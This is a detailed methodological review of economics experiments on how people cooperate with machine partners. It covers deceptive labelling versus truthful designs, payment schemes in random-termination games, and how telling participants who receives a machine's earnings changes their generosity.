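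Participants in Makovi and colleagues' baseline condition saw only the group's total, and the gap still appeared. Mutzner and colleagues' participants also saw only the total, but that can't fully explain why they found no label effect.

The number of supposed machines is a more likely explanation. In Makovi and colleagues' baseline condition, the experimenters also told some groups that only one or two of their partners were machines. These groups contributed as much as groups told that all their partners were human. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that a human majority protects cooperation, but the result for groups with two supposed machines suggests that a single human partner may be enough.

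Contributions seem to have dropped only when no human partner was left. If participants simply cared about how much money went to other people, contributions should have fallen with each additional machine. But this comparison was exploratory, and there were probably only about 40 groups of each kind, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed. The two studies also differed in other ways. For instance, Makovi and colleagues recruited only in the United States, while more than a third of Mutzner and colleagues' participants were South African. An experiment could test the explanation directly by randomly assigning groups to zero, one, two or three supposed machines, with the same payoffs and participants from the same source.

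## Whether to deceive participants, and truthful substitutes

Makovi and colleagues labelled human partners as machines to isolate the effect of the label. With a real machine, they could not have separated that effect from the effect of how the program played, since a few odd moves can derail cooperation in a repeated game. They write that the research "would not be possible" without deception, but grant that other work might solve the problem with a different design.

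The case for deception depends on later rounds, when participants have begun to react to their partners' behaviour. In a one-round game, or in the first round of a longer one, participants have not yet seen any of that behaviour, so an experimenter can pair some with people and others with a program, label both truthfully, and attribute to the label any difference in how participants play. Participants may expect a program to play differently from a person, but they would expect the same if they were falsely told that a person was a program.

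### What deception costs other researchers

Economists worry that deceived participants will distrust other researchers' studies. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested this by lying to some participants about who their partners were. At the University of California, Berkeley, 261 people played a trust game, in which one player could send up to $20, the experimenters tripled it, and the other player decided how much to return. In half of the sessions, 132 people played each other. The other 129 people received the same instructions, but a computer simulated their partners. These participants were told about the deception while they waited for their cheques.

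A few weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to an apparently unrelated session. Those who came played a dictator game and a prisoner's dilemma with real partners, and chose repeatedly between safer and riskier lotteries.

| | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned for the later session | 58% | 51% |
| Women who returned | 66% | 43% |
| Men who returned | 48% | 65% |
| Defected in the prisoner's dilemma | 65% | 68% |
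| Kept in the dictator game, out of $20 | $14.58 | $14.92 |
| Made inconsistent lottery choices | 3% | 14% |

Jamison and colleagues expected deceived participants to suspect another hidden computer and cooperate less. They found no significant difference in cooperation, but the sample was small. By a rough calculation, deception could have lowered the defection rate by up to 13 percentage points or raised it by up to 18.

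Deception most clearly affected who returned. Deceived women came back less often, and this was the only difference in return rates that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Deceived men came back more often, which offset much of the women's decrease in the overall rate. A later experimenter could therefore get a different mix of people without noticing.

The lottery result is harder to interpret. In that task, which involved no partner, nine of the 65 deceived participants chose inconsistently, compared with two of the other 77. The nine may have stopped taking the research seriously. Alternatively, people who had not understood the deception may have been more willing to return and more likely to misunderstand the lotteries.

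Other studies have found less harm. *What is considered deception in experimental economics?* (Charness, Samek and van de Ven, 2021) describes a similar experiment by Barrera and Simpson, in which deception changed what participants believed about researchers' honesty but not how they behaved later. It also cites a study by Krasnow and co-authors, in which suspicious participants made much the same choices as trusting ones.

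*The Costs of Deception* (Ortmann and Hertwig, 2002) reviews evidence from psychology because psychologists have deceived participants far more often than economists have. An earlier review had found that only 16 of 88 deception studies tried to measure suspicion, and in those 16 a median of 4 percent of participants were suspicious. Later studies with different criteria typically found that between a third and two thirds were. Ortmann and Hertwig conclude that people who have been deceived become suspicious, and that this probably affects the decisions of a fair number of them.

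There is little evidence that distrust spreads to people who have only heard about deception, but Hertwig and Ortmann (2002), in *Deception in experiments*, note that surprisingly few studies have looked for such an effect, so its size is largely unknown.

Suspicion can also weaken the effect of a false label in the deceptive study itself, and participants can doubt even true statements. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Gruetzner, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants punished people who reported not using a language model more harshly than people who had actually not used one. Those reports came from other participants, though, and participants may trust an experimenter more.

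### What researchers and students find acceptable

Makovi and colleagues support their design by citing the survey by Charness and colleagues as evidence that many economists would allow deception in cases like theirs. The survey covered 756 researchers in experimental economics and 445 students from three universities' participant pools. Respondents rated seven practices from 1 to 7 on how deceptive each was, and on how appropriate it would be if an important question could not be answered well any other way. Three of the practices are relevant to human–AI experiments.

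| Practice | Deceptive: researchers | Deceptive: students | Appropriate: researchers | Appropriate: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using actors or computers without telling participants | 5.33 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 5.29 |
| Relying on participants to misinterpret the instructions | 4.78 | 4.30 | 3.70 | 4.88 |
| Announcing 10 rounds, then adding 10 more | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.75 | 4.82 |

The survey by Charness and colleagues gives weak support for false labels. It assumed that researchers should avoid explicit lies, and asked about omissions and misleading language. Of the seven practices, researchers rated using actors or computers without telling participants as the most deceptive. Only about 20 percent gave it a 6 or 7 for appropriateness, even if there was no alternative.

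Students minded hidden actors and computers less, even though their version of the question stated outright that participants would believe they were dealing with someone like themselves. Three quarters said they would not take part less often if they learned they had been deceived. But students who dislike deception may have ignored the survey or already left the participant pool. Only 27 percent knew that their laboratory had a policy against deception, and a policy that participants have never heard of can do little to make them believe the instructions.

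Charness and colleagues also quote four conditions under which the economist David Cooper would permit deception. The deception must cause no more harm than an ordinary experiment, the study must be prohibitively difficult without it, participants must learn the truth afterwards, and the study must be valuable enough to justify deceiving them. For research on machine partners, the difficulty condition is the most disputed, because it depends on how good the truthful alternatives are.

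### Simulated AI and misstated accuracy

Researchers in human–computer interaction have no comparable norm. Collins's essay *The AI behind the curtain* (2026) criticizes the common practices of presenting a fictitious AI and misdescribing a real one.

In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and co-authors, participants chose which ingredient to replace to make a meal low in carbohydrates. They received advice from a "simulated AI" that correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates 75 percent of the time. The researchers simulated the AI instead of training a model so that they could control how often the advice was wrong and in what way. Collins points out that participants may follow advice less if they doubt it comes from an AI, and that researchers rarely test whether a substitute produces the same behaviour as a real system.

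Researchers can control how often an AI errs without making up its answers. They could run a real model on several hundred meals, select 20 on which it was right 15 times, and tell participants that they chose the cases to include 15 correct answers. If the study is about how people discover an AI's accuracy for themselves, researchers could disclose the selection without saying how many answers were correct.

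The other example is a 2022 study of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first piece of information, by Rastogi and colleagues. They told participants that an AI was 85 percent accurate and selected practice cases for which this was true. Its accuracy was 70.8 percent on the full training data and 66.5 percent on the test data. In one phase, the researchers also reversed some of its predictions, which left 58.3 percent correct.

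Collins objects that the researchers had given participants good reason to trust the AI. Someone who expects to be right 70 percent of the time should follow an adviser they believe is right 85 percent of the time. When such a person follows bad advice, the experimenter cannot tell whether they were anchoring or responding sensibly to false information. Rastogi and co-authors reply that an AI's accuracy can drop in practice on unfamiliar data. That is a reason to study such a drop, but researchers can do so without giving participants a false accuracy figure.

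Collins chose familiar papers and did not survey the field, so we can't tell from the essay how common these practices are. Collins argues convincingly that one excuse for deception has weakened, because language models now make it easy to put a working AI into an experiment. Researchers who do so have less control over what the AI does.

### Saying nothing, or saying something literally true

The simplest substitute for deception is to leave the partner's identity out of the instructions, as Crandall and co-authors did, but a study that does this can't measure the effect of labelling the partner as a human or an AI.

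Experimenters can also mislead participants by leaving information out. Ortmann and Hertwig observe that participants may reasonably assume the other players are the people in the room. They argue that violating such an assumption can create suspicion, whether the experimenter lies or omits something.

Researchers can also choose words that are true but suggest more than they state. Collins describes how Logg, Minson and Moore did this in experiments published in 2019. In one, 202 participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and all received the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that this was the average estimate of earlier participants. Others read that an algorithm had run calculations based on earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were accurate because the algorithm only averaged those estimates.

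This design holds the advice constant, so any difference in responses must come from how the advice is described. It is less clear what that difference shows about attitudes to algorithms. In another of the experiments, participants read that an algorithm had estimated how attractive someone would seem to a particular person, based on a written description. Collins would have assumed that a program had analysed the text. If participants assumed the same, the experiment measured their trust in a program that did not exist.

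The researchers surveyed by Charness and colleagues were no more lenient towards this kind of wording than towards hidden computers, and they rated relying on misinterpretation the least appropriate of all seven practices. Experimenters can check for misinterpretation by asking participants afterwards what they think the algorithm did. If the effect appears only among those who got it wrong, the wording produced it by misleading them, as a lie would.

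### Announcing the odds

Experimenters can also tell participants truthfully that the partner may be a person or a program, and how likely each is. They can vary the odds to measure the effect of participants' beliefs about the partner while keeping the actual partner the same.

Suppose one group has a 10 percent chance of a program and another has a 90 percent chance. The experimenter compares only those participants, in both groups, whose partner is in fact human. If cooperation changes in proportion to the stated chance, then

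observed difference = (0.9 − 0.1) × effect of the label.

A label that lowers cooperation by 10 points would produce a difference of 8 points. The main drawback is the large sample required. Only one in ten participants in the second group has a human partner, so that group needs 1,000 participants to yield 100 usable ones. The other 900, who have program partners, provide a second comparison.

Participants' beliefs about their partner also shift during play. Suppose the announced odds of facing a person or a program are even, people open with cooperation half the time, and the program always does. A cooperative first move then raises the chance that the partner is a program from one half to two thirds, and a defection lowers it to zero. Beliefs stay close to the announced odds only if the program plays much as people do.

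The assumption of proportionality may also be wrong. People who are unsure whether their partner is a person or a machine might not behave halfway between how they treat each.

### Asking for a decision for each case

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested both uncertainty about the partner and full disclosure, without false labels. In the experiment, 2,905 people made decisions in five one-round games, and ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players in each interaction. That player received the money whether or not ChatGPT decided, so a less generous decision towards ChatGPT still cost a person money.

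In the transparent treatments, participants made two decisions, one to apply if the other player had decided personally and one to apply if ChatGPT had. In some of these treatments, ChatGPT took over at random half the time, while in others the other player chose whether to delegate. In the opaque treatments, participants knew that the other player could delegate, but they made a single decision without knowing whether that player had done so.

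The table shows decisions in the transparent treatments. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is best for both players, but cooperating alone is costly. In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject an offer, which leaves both with nothing.

| Decision | Towards a person | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
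| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

All these differences are statistically significant. Participants received no feedback between games, so they cannot have been reacting to how ChatGPT played. For decisions like these, experimenters can measure a machine penalty without deceiving anyone.

Asking for both decisions may exaggerate the difference, because it encourages participants to treat the two cases differently. Charness and colleagues cite a review which found that effects measured by asking for a decision in every possible case also appeared when people responded to one actual situation. Researchers could check for exaggeration directly by giving some participants only one partner, described truthfully.

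Uncertainty about whether a partner was an AI had a different effect from disclosure. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the decisions into an index of how much they raised payoffs. Where the AI was not personalized and players could delegate openly, the index was 0.71 towards people who had not delegated and 0.63 towards ChatGPT. In the opaque treatments, where delegation was hidden, players delegated about 41 percent of decisions, so the index would have been about 0.68 if participants had averaged their behaviour towards the two kinds of partner. It was actually 0.71, the same as towards a known human.

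Participants thus seem to have given an unknown partner the benefit of the doubt, even though they expected others to delegate. An experimenter who tells participants that their partner is equally likely to be a human or a machine might therefore find almost no penalty, even when a definite machine label would produce one. This experiment did not test whether people still give the benefit of the doubt when the partner is 90 percent likely to be a machine.

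Asking participants for a decision in every case becomes impractical in repeated games. Three rounds of a prisoner's dilemma can produce 64 different histories, and a complete plan needs a decision for each. Experimenters could ask only for an opening move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, or ten decisions in total for two kinds of partner. Participants then could not say, for instance, that they would forgive one defection but not two.

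Another substitute for hidden computer players is Bardsley's conditional information lottery, which the researchers surveyed by Charness and colleagues suggested most often. Participants complete several tasks, knowing that only one is real and pays money and that the others contain invented information, but not which one is real. Since a decision counts only if the task is real, they should treat every description as true. In one of the invented tasks, an experimenter could describe the partner as a machine and show moves recorded from a person. With ten tasks, however, each task's expected stakes fall to a tenth. Participants also have to reason about a condition they cannot observe, and those in Duffy and co-authors' experiment often made mistakes with a simpler problem.

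### A program that copies recorded people

In repeated games, the best alternative to deception is a real program that plays like a person. Blonski and colleagues truthfully described such a program to participants, who still cooperated with it less than with each other.

At the start of each supergame, the program selects one participant from the human-only sessions that had the same continuation probability. In each round, it looks for times when that person faced exactly the same history. If the person cooperated in three of four such cases, the program cooperates with 75 percent probability. If there is no match, it matches only the previous round. If that person never experienced such a round, it uses the choices of everyone who did.

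The copy is least accurate when it has few records. Each person played ten supergames. At a continuation probability of 0.4, that is about 17 decisions on average, ten of them opening moves. At 0.85 it is about 67, but longer games have many more possible histories. In both cases the program must often leave out part of the history, which may include an earlier defection that the person would have remembered.

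The program also draws on a person's whole session, mixing early choices with late ones. At the two lower probabilities, people cooperated less with each other as they gained experience, so by the final supergames the program was probably more cooperative than human partners at the same stage. If anything, this should have narrowed the gap in participants' cooperation. The gap tended to widen, so this flaw is unlikely to explain it.

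A more serious limit is that participants knew the program imitated people, so they may have treated it differently from a machine whose purpose they did not know. Researchers interested in the broader label could tell participants only that a computer program makes their partner's decisions. Makovi and colleagues described their supposed machines in almost the same way, but here the description would be true.

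### Could the public goods experiment have been truthful?

Makovi and colleagues reject using data from all-human groups because people behave differently when they believe their partners are machines. But measuring the direct effect of the label requires partners who behave the same under both labels, and programs that copy play from all-human groups would come close to that. The false labels did not keep partners' behavior the same, because participants in the machine-labelled groups also faced partners who contributed less.

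Deception is necessary, however, to study how cooperation develops in a group of people who all wrongly believe that the others are machines, because an experimenter can't make participants certain of something false by telling them the truth. Makovi and colleagues point out that people also mistake each other for machines outside the laboratory, for example on social media.

Copying people is also harder in this game than in a prisoner's dilemma. If contributions are whole numbers from 0 to 20, four players can produce 194,481 different outcomes in one round, not counting rewards or punishments. Exact histories would almost never recur, so the program would need a statistical model of how people respond. Researchers could test the model by comparing its choices with those of people in new all-human groups.

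They could also tell participants the odds. Suppose they want 40 groups of four people, and they truthfully tell every participant that there is a 90 percent chance of playing with three programs. The 160 people in those groups must be a tenth of all participants, so another 1,440 have to play with programs. (Having programs in 90 percent of the groups would not be enough. Each of those 360 groups would include only one person, so only 69 percent of participants would play with programs.) At the baseline fee of $1.50 plus a bonus of $2.00 to $3.20, the extra participants would cost roughly $5,000 to $7,000 before platform charges.

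That is expensive but not prohibitive. The greater risk is that participants would still treat their partners as human, even though the odds are against it. A cheap pilot study could test this by asking people for a single contribution at several different odds, with no feedback.

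## Which rounds to pay for when the ending is random: Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo

With random termination, a selfish player's reason to cooperate depends on which rounds the experimenter pays for, as well as on the continuation probability, δ. Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2012), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, compared three schemes:

- Every round: participants earn all their points from the supergame.
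- Last round: participants earn only their points from the round in which the supergame happens to stop.
- Random round: after the supergame ends, the computer draws one of the rounds played, and participants earn their points from that round.

In theory, the first two schemes give the same incentives to risk-neutral participants, who judge a gamble only by its average payoff. The third gives the current round too much weight. Sherstyuk and colleagues tested this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the results supported the theory.

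### How much each round counts

A round can affect pay only if the supergame reaches it. The supergame reaches round t with probability δ^(t−1), so if the experimenter pays for every round, that probability is the round's weight in a participant's expected earnings.

With last-round pay, round t counts only if the supergame ends there, which happens with probability (1 − δ)δ^(t−1). This multiplies every round's weight by 1 − δ, so the rounds keep their relative importance. To pay the same amount on average, the experimenter can multiply the value of a point by 1 ÷ (1 − δ), which is five at δ = 0.8.

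With random-round pay, each round of a supergame that lasts N rounds has a 1/N chance of counting. A supergame lasts exactly N rounds with probability (1 − δ)δ^(N−1). The weight of round t is the sum over all lengths that include it:

Σ (1 − δ)δ^(N−1) ÷ N, for N = t, t + 1, t + 2, …

At δ = 0.8, for example, 20 percent of supergames end after one round, and in those round one always counts toward payment. Another 16 percent end after two rounds, and round one counts in half of them. It counts in a third of the 12.8 percent that end after three rounds, and so on. Round one therefore has a weight of 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.043 + … = 0.40.

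| Round | Every round | Last round | Random round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.402 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 0.202 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.102 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.134 | 0.027 | 0.010 |

In the first two columns, each round is worth 80 percent as much as the one before. With random-round pay, round two is worth half as much as round one. At the start of a supergame, all later rounds together are worth four times as much as round one under the first two schemes, but only 1.5 times as much under random-round pay.

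### What this does to cooperation

The running payoffs (R = 30, T = 37, P = 17 and S = 0) show how much this matters. Scale the weights so that they add up to one, and let w be the weight of round one. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, constant cooperation earns R on average and constant defection earns wT + (1 − w)P. Cooperation earns at least as much if

1 − w ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = 0.35.

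The left-hand side is the share of the total weight that falls on later rounds. If the experimenter pays for every round or for the last one, this share is simply δ, which gives the familiar threshold of 0.35. With random-round pay, the sum above gives

w = −ln(1 − δ) × (1 − δ) ÷ δ,

and δ has to be at least 0.55.

A δ of 0.8 is still well above that, but the payment scheme also affects how confident a participant must be that the partner will reciprocate. If the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, random-round pay raises the probability of grim trigger needed to make cooperation worthwhile from 27 to 58 percent. For a player who considers the two strategies equally likely, the lowest δ at which cooperation is worthwhile rises from 0.65 to 0.84.

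In a human–AI study, the choice of payment rule could create or hide a machine penalty. Suppose participants care only about money and think that a person will reciprocate with 70 percent probability and a machine with 40 percent. If the experimenter pays for every round, they should start by cooperating with both. If the experimenter pays for one random round, they should cooperate with the person and defect against the machine, even though their beliefs have not changed.

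### Why later rounds don't solve the problem

The distortion is greatest in round one and fades as the supergame continues. When δ = 0.5, later rounds have 31 percent of the weight at the start, less than the 35 percent needed to sustain cooperation. Once players reach round two, rounds three onwards have 37 percent of the remaining weight, which is enough. Two selfish players could therefore defect in round one and start cooperating in round two because of the payment scheme, and an experimenter might easily conclude that they had learned to trust each other.

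Chandrasekhar and Xandri (2022), in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games*, describe a similar problem in experiments on saving. Participants who should spend a constant or growing amount in each round may instead spend a lot early and less later. They would appear to be learning to save when they are only responding to the payment method.

Discarding the early rounds would reduce the distortion from random-round pay but might not remove it. In a 2009 experiment on risk sharing, Charness and Genicot noted that incentives under this scheme approach the intended ones in later rounds, but Chandrasekhar and Xandri object that this happens slowly. At δ = 0.9, future rounds start with about 30 percent of the importance they should have relative to the current round, and by round ten they have only about 65 percent.

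Meanwhile, participants paid for a random round have less and less at stake. With δ = 0.8, the chance that the current round will count is 40 percent in round one but only about 8 percent for someone who has reached round ten, because the draw then includes at least nine other rounds. With last-round pay, the chance is 20 percent in every round. So by the time random-round incentives have roughly the right proportions, participants may hardly care what they do.

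Researchers also disagree about what to call the distortion. According to Chandrasekhar and Xandri, Sherstyuk and colleagues argue that random-round pay makes participants time-inconsistent, meaning that they would abandon their earlier plans even if nothing unexpected happened. Chandrasekhar and Xandri show that it does not. For example, the relative weight of rounds five and six is the same whether a participant looks ahead from round one or has already reached round five. A participant may plan from the start to behave differently in different rounds, and then follow that plan.

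Because the weights are known exactly, researchers who have already run an experiment with random-round pay can recalculate what the theory predicts for it and avoid testing the data against the wrong threshold. They still can't tell how participants would have played under another payment scheme.

### Every round or only the last?

If random-round pay is unsuitable, experimenters have to choose between the other two schemes. According to Fréchette and Yuksel, Sherstyuk and colleagues' experiment found no difference in behaviour between them. An earlier version of the research, *Payment schemes in random-termination experimental games* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues, 2011), concluded that paying for every round seemed to work best at getting participants to think ahead. The evidence against random-round pay is therefore more consistent than the evidence that the other two schemes are interchangeable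 in practice.

In theory, the advantage of last-round pay is that its incentives do not depend on participants' attitudes to risk. When the experimenter pays for every round, someone who values an extra pound less as their earnings grow will care less about the next round after a profitable start than after a poor one. Because of this wealth effect, the same decision can carry different incentives in two supergames with the same δ.

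With last-round pay, a round earns nothing if the game continues past it, so players have no accumulated earnings to consider. Chandrasekhar and Xandri prove that, within a broad class of payment schemes, this is the only one that preserves the intended incentives for every attitude to risk. Their result covers games in which players discount the future at a constant rate, as in the standard theory of repeated games.

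Attitudes to risk can still affect how people play. Suppose a participant's satisfaction rises with the square root of the amount earned, so that going from 0 to 17 points matters more than going from 17 to 34. With last-round pay at δ = 0.8, this participant should cooperate in the first round only if there is at least a 46 percent chance that the partner plays grim trigger. For a risk-neutral participant, the threshold is 27 percent. The difference comes mainly from the sucker's payoff of zero. A participant could cooperate with a partner for nine rounds and still earn nothing if the partner defects in the tenth and the supergame ends there.

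How much wealth effects matter depends on the stakes. Fréchette and Yuksel, discussing a related problem with shrinking payoffs, argue that the levels of risk aversion usually seen in the laboratory should make little practical difference in most repeated-game experiments. Chandrasekhar and Xandri are more concerned, because some studies have found risk aversion even when stakes were low. They also point to experiments in developing countries, where participants can earn a lot relative to a day's wage. For a game worth a few pounds, paying for every round is probably reasonable, and it is easier to explain.

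### When it makes sense to pay for one decision

Economists often pay for one randomly chosen decision, with good reason. In *Incentives in Experiments*, Healy, Azrieli and Chambers analysed which payment schemes give people a reason to choose what they prefer when they make several decisions.

Suppose a participant makes two choices, and a coin toss determines which one the experimenter will honour. A participant who picks the preferred option both times gets a preferred option however the coin lands. Any other pair of choices would be worse on at least one side of the coin and better on neither, so it is a dominated gamble. Healy and colleagues assume only that people never choose dominated gambles. (They call this monotonicity, but it differs from the condition of that name in Smith's theory of induced value.) They prove that, under this assumption alone, paying for one randomly chosen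 decision is essentially the only scheme that gives people no reason to misrepresent their preferences. The result does not require participants to be risk-neutral.

Paying for every decision can also work, but it needs a different assumption, "no complementarities at the top". Roughly, this means that people who take their favourite option from each decision also end up with their favourite combination. An explanation of the research from Ohio State University gives an example where this fails. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer a safe treasury bill to any single stock. But if the experimenter asks for several such choices and pays for all of them, the same person might choose the stock every time, because a portfolio of stocks can be much less risky than one stock. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the person likes risk.

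This is a form of hedging, which can also occur in games with machine partners. A participant who doesn't know whether programs reciprocate might cooperate in some supergames and defect in others to be sure of a middling total. If only one supergame counts, mixing strategies no longer guarantees a middling result. Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016), in *Experimental methods*, describe paying for only some decisions as a way to avoid hedging and wealth effects, with larger stakes to offset the lower chance that each decision will count.

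### Why a supergame is different from a round

The coin-toss argument applies to separate decisions, but the rounds of a supergame are linked because the partner can retaliate in later ones. An experimenter who pays for one randomly chosen round is paying for one part of a plan that makes sense only as a whole.

Early rounds have no extra weight if the number of rounds is fixed. In a 20-round game, each round has a one-in-20 chance of being the one paid, so all have equal weight, as they would if the experimenter paid for every round. If participants don't know when the game will end, they can only guess the weights, and those who think it might stop early should give more weight to the early rounds.

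Whole supergames are much closer to separate decisions, especially if participants meet a new partner each time. Anwar and Georgalos paid for every round of one supergame out of seven. This divided the weight of every round by seven, so the relative weights and the threshold of 0.35 stayed the same. This holds only if the computer draws the supergame after all of them are over. If participants knew earlier which one would count, they would have no financial reason to think about the rest.

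On a fixed budget, paying for one supergame also lets researchers offer larger sums for each decision. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, defecting on a cooperating partner gained 56 pence if that supergame counted. Paying for all seven at the same total cost would have reduced the gain to eight pence. The average gain is the same, because each supergame has only a one-in-seven chance of counting, but participants may take the larger sum more seriously.

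This approach makes participants' earnings depend more on luck. At eight pence per point, two people who always cooperate earn £2.40 each from a supergame that lasts one round and £24 each from one that lasts ten. Chandrasekhar and Xandri recommend drawing one supergame and paying only for its last round, which would remove this difference. To keep average pay the same at δ = 0.8, a point would have to be worth 40 pence. Two cooperators would then earn £12 each however long the supergame lasted, but a cooperator whose partner defected in the last round would earn nothing beyond the fixed fee.

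Chandrasekhar and Xandri report that 56 percent of the experiments in Azrieli, Chambers and Healy's survey of leading journals paid for every round, and 37.5 percent paid for one or several rounds chosen at random. Almost half of the papers gave no justification for their payment scheme.

### When the partner is a program

The payment weights apply to the human participant. A program follows the rule or objective its designers gave it, regardless of how the experimenter pays people.

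In Duffy and co-authors' experiment, participants played against a grim-trigger robot and were paid for the whole supergame. If they had been paid for one random round of it instead, the δ above which cooperation is the best response would have risen from 0.5 to about 0.72, even though the robot's strategy stayed the same. At δ = 0.7, constant defection would have earned 76.4 points on average and constant cooperation 75. Participants in the first two samples would then have done best by defecting at all six values of δ, and an experimenter using the usual formula would have wrongly counted defection as an error at two of them.

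A fixed program also can't adapt to a payment scheme that makes early cooperation unattractive. In the earlier example with δ = 0.5, two people could defect in round one and begin cooperating in round two, but a grim-trigger program would never cooperate again after its partner's first defection.

An algorithm that learns may weigh future rounds differently from the participant. If designers trained a program to maximise its total points over a supergame, while the experimenter paid the participant for one random round, the program would act more patiently than the person. Experimenters could describe the payment scheme in a language model's instructions, but would need to check whether this changes its decisions.

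The difference matters most when a study compares human and machine partners. Random-round pay gives both members of a human pair less reason to cooperate, and each may expect the other to defect as a result. When the partner is a program, only the participant's incentives change. Random-round pay could therefore reduce cooperation more between two people than between a person and a program, which would make the machine penalty look smaller than it does when every round is paid.

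Programs can also connect supergames that the experimenter meant to keep separate. If an algorithm keeps learning from one supergame to the next, or a language model still has the earlier games in its context, a participant's choices in the first supergame may affect how the program plays in the fifth. Resetting the program before each supergame prevents this, as long as participants know about the reset.

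## Who receives the machine's earnings: von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis

Payment schemes determine what a participant's points are worth. A machine partner also earns points, but it can't spend money. Generosity towards the machine reduces the participant's pay, but whether anyone benefits depends on what the experimenter does with the machine's points. Participants' choices may also depend on what the experimenter tells them about those points.

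Von Schenk and colleagues examined how earlier experiments had dealt with this problem, and then tested how much it matters.

### What participants in 160 studies learned

| What experimenters told participants about the machine's earnings | Studies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 132 |
| The machine earns them | 14 |
| A token player, who has no part in the game, receives them | 7 |
| Nobody receives them | 5 |
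| The machine's programmer receives them | 2 |

In more than four out of five studies, participants had to guess who would receive the machine's earnings. Experimenters told participants in only nine studies that a person would get the money.

In much of the older research, it made sense not to say who received the machine's earnings, because experimenters used computer players precisely to remove concern for the other side. The omission becomes a problem when they want to measure that concern. Some recent studies are no clearer. In the main text of their experiment with language models, Wang and colleagues give the exchange rate for participants' points (0.06 yuan each) but don't say what happened to the agents' points.

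Telling participants that the machine earns the money also leaves it unclear who they think benefits. Von Schenk and colleagues cite a survey in which 299 people rated their agreement with statements about machines and money from 0 to 100. Respondents mostly disagreed that machines need or desire money (an average of 26, compared with 83 for humans), but tended to agree that a machine can behave as if it does (65). Participants may therefore take "the machine earns" as a description of how the program plays and still assume that nobody benefits.

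### The experiment

In the online experiment, 899 people in the United States made decisions, and another 299 were recipients. Each decision-maker played one of two games. In the dictator game, they chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a passive partner, one of which was always better for them. In the reciprocity game, the partner could either settle on a fixed division or let the participant choose between two others. Participants stated in advance what they would choose if the partner let them, so the partner's actual move could not influence their choice. The experimenters paid for one of the 30 choices, drawn at random, and participants earned £2.23 on average for about nine minutes.

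The table shows how often participants chose the less selfish option, with both games combined. Each row represents about 150 decision-makers.

| Partner | Who receives the partner's earnings | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | A token player | 24.3% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | No information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
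| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

People did not share significantly more or less when they had no information about who received the machine's earnings than when the machine kept the money. In the dictator game alone, people were almost twice as willing to share when there was a token player as when they had no information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's project summary, *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. For both games together, the ratio is about 1.7.

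Participants treated the programmer and the token player much alike, although only the programmer had done anything to earn the money. The programmer was one of the experimenters, who kept the money for the research budget. Money that went to nobody presumably stayed in the same budget. If so, the two outcomes were the same, but people shared two and a half times as often when the experimenters described the outcome as a payment to a person.

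When no person would benefit and the generous option did not increase the total, 3 to 5 percent of participants still chose it. Von Schenk and colleagues attribute this mostly to confusion or to a wish to look good to the experimenter, so kindness probably does not explain all of the sharing with unpaid machines.

### One decision under three rules

Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much participants cared about their partner's earnings compared with their own. Participants who are ahead of their partner give the partner's money a weight of β and their own a weight of 1 − β. They would therefore give up β ÷ (1 − β) pounds to raise the partner's earnings by £1.

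The estimate of β was 0.35 for a human partner, 0.24 for a machine with a token player, and close to zero both when no person received the money and when participants had no information. At these values, people would give up just over 50 pence to raise another person's earnings by £1, about 32 pence if the money reached a person through a machine, and almost nothing in the other two cases.

Suppose a participant can either keep £10 and leave the partner £2, or share by keeping £9 and leaving the partner £6. Sharing costs the participant £1 and gives the partner £4 more. The table shows what a participant should do if they value each pound that reaches another person at 32 pence.

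| Rule | What the extra £4 is worth to the participant | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A token player receives it | 4 × £0.32 = £1.28 | Share |
| Nobody receives it | £0 | Keep |
| No information, and the participant sees a 50% chance that a person receives it | 0.5 × £1.28 = £0.64 | Keep |

This participant is equally kind in all three cases. Without information, they would share only if they were at least 78 percent sure that a person would get the money (1 ÷ 1.28).

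The same caution applies to a statistical model that sorted participants into types. It classed 11 percent of those with a human partner as "spiteful", meaning that they preferred the partner to have less, but 55 percent of those who knew that nobody received the machine's money. Few participants gave up their own money to reduce a machine's earnings, so many of those classed as spiteful may have just taken the larger payoff.

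### What people believe when nobody tells them

After the game, participants in the no-information treatment wrote down what they thought happened to the machine's earnings. The most common answer, at 42 percent, was that nobody received them. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 new people who did not play, and only 18 percent of their answers were that nobody received the earnings. The researchers conclude that participants formed self-serving beliefs, since it is easier to keep the money if you think nobody loses by it.

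This is plausible, but the evidence has several weaknesses. Participants gave their answers after making their choices, so some may have adopted the belief to justify selfish choices they had already made. The researchers also recruited the second group separately instead of assigning people at random to play or only read, and a different assistant classified the answers. The published percentages and test results imply that the comparison used only 105 answers from the players, although that treatment had about 150 people.

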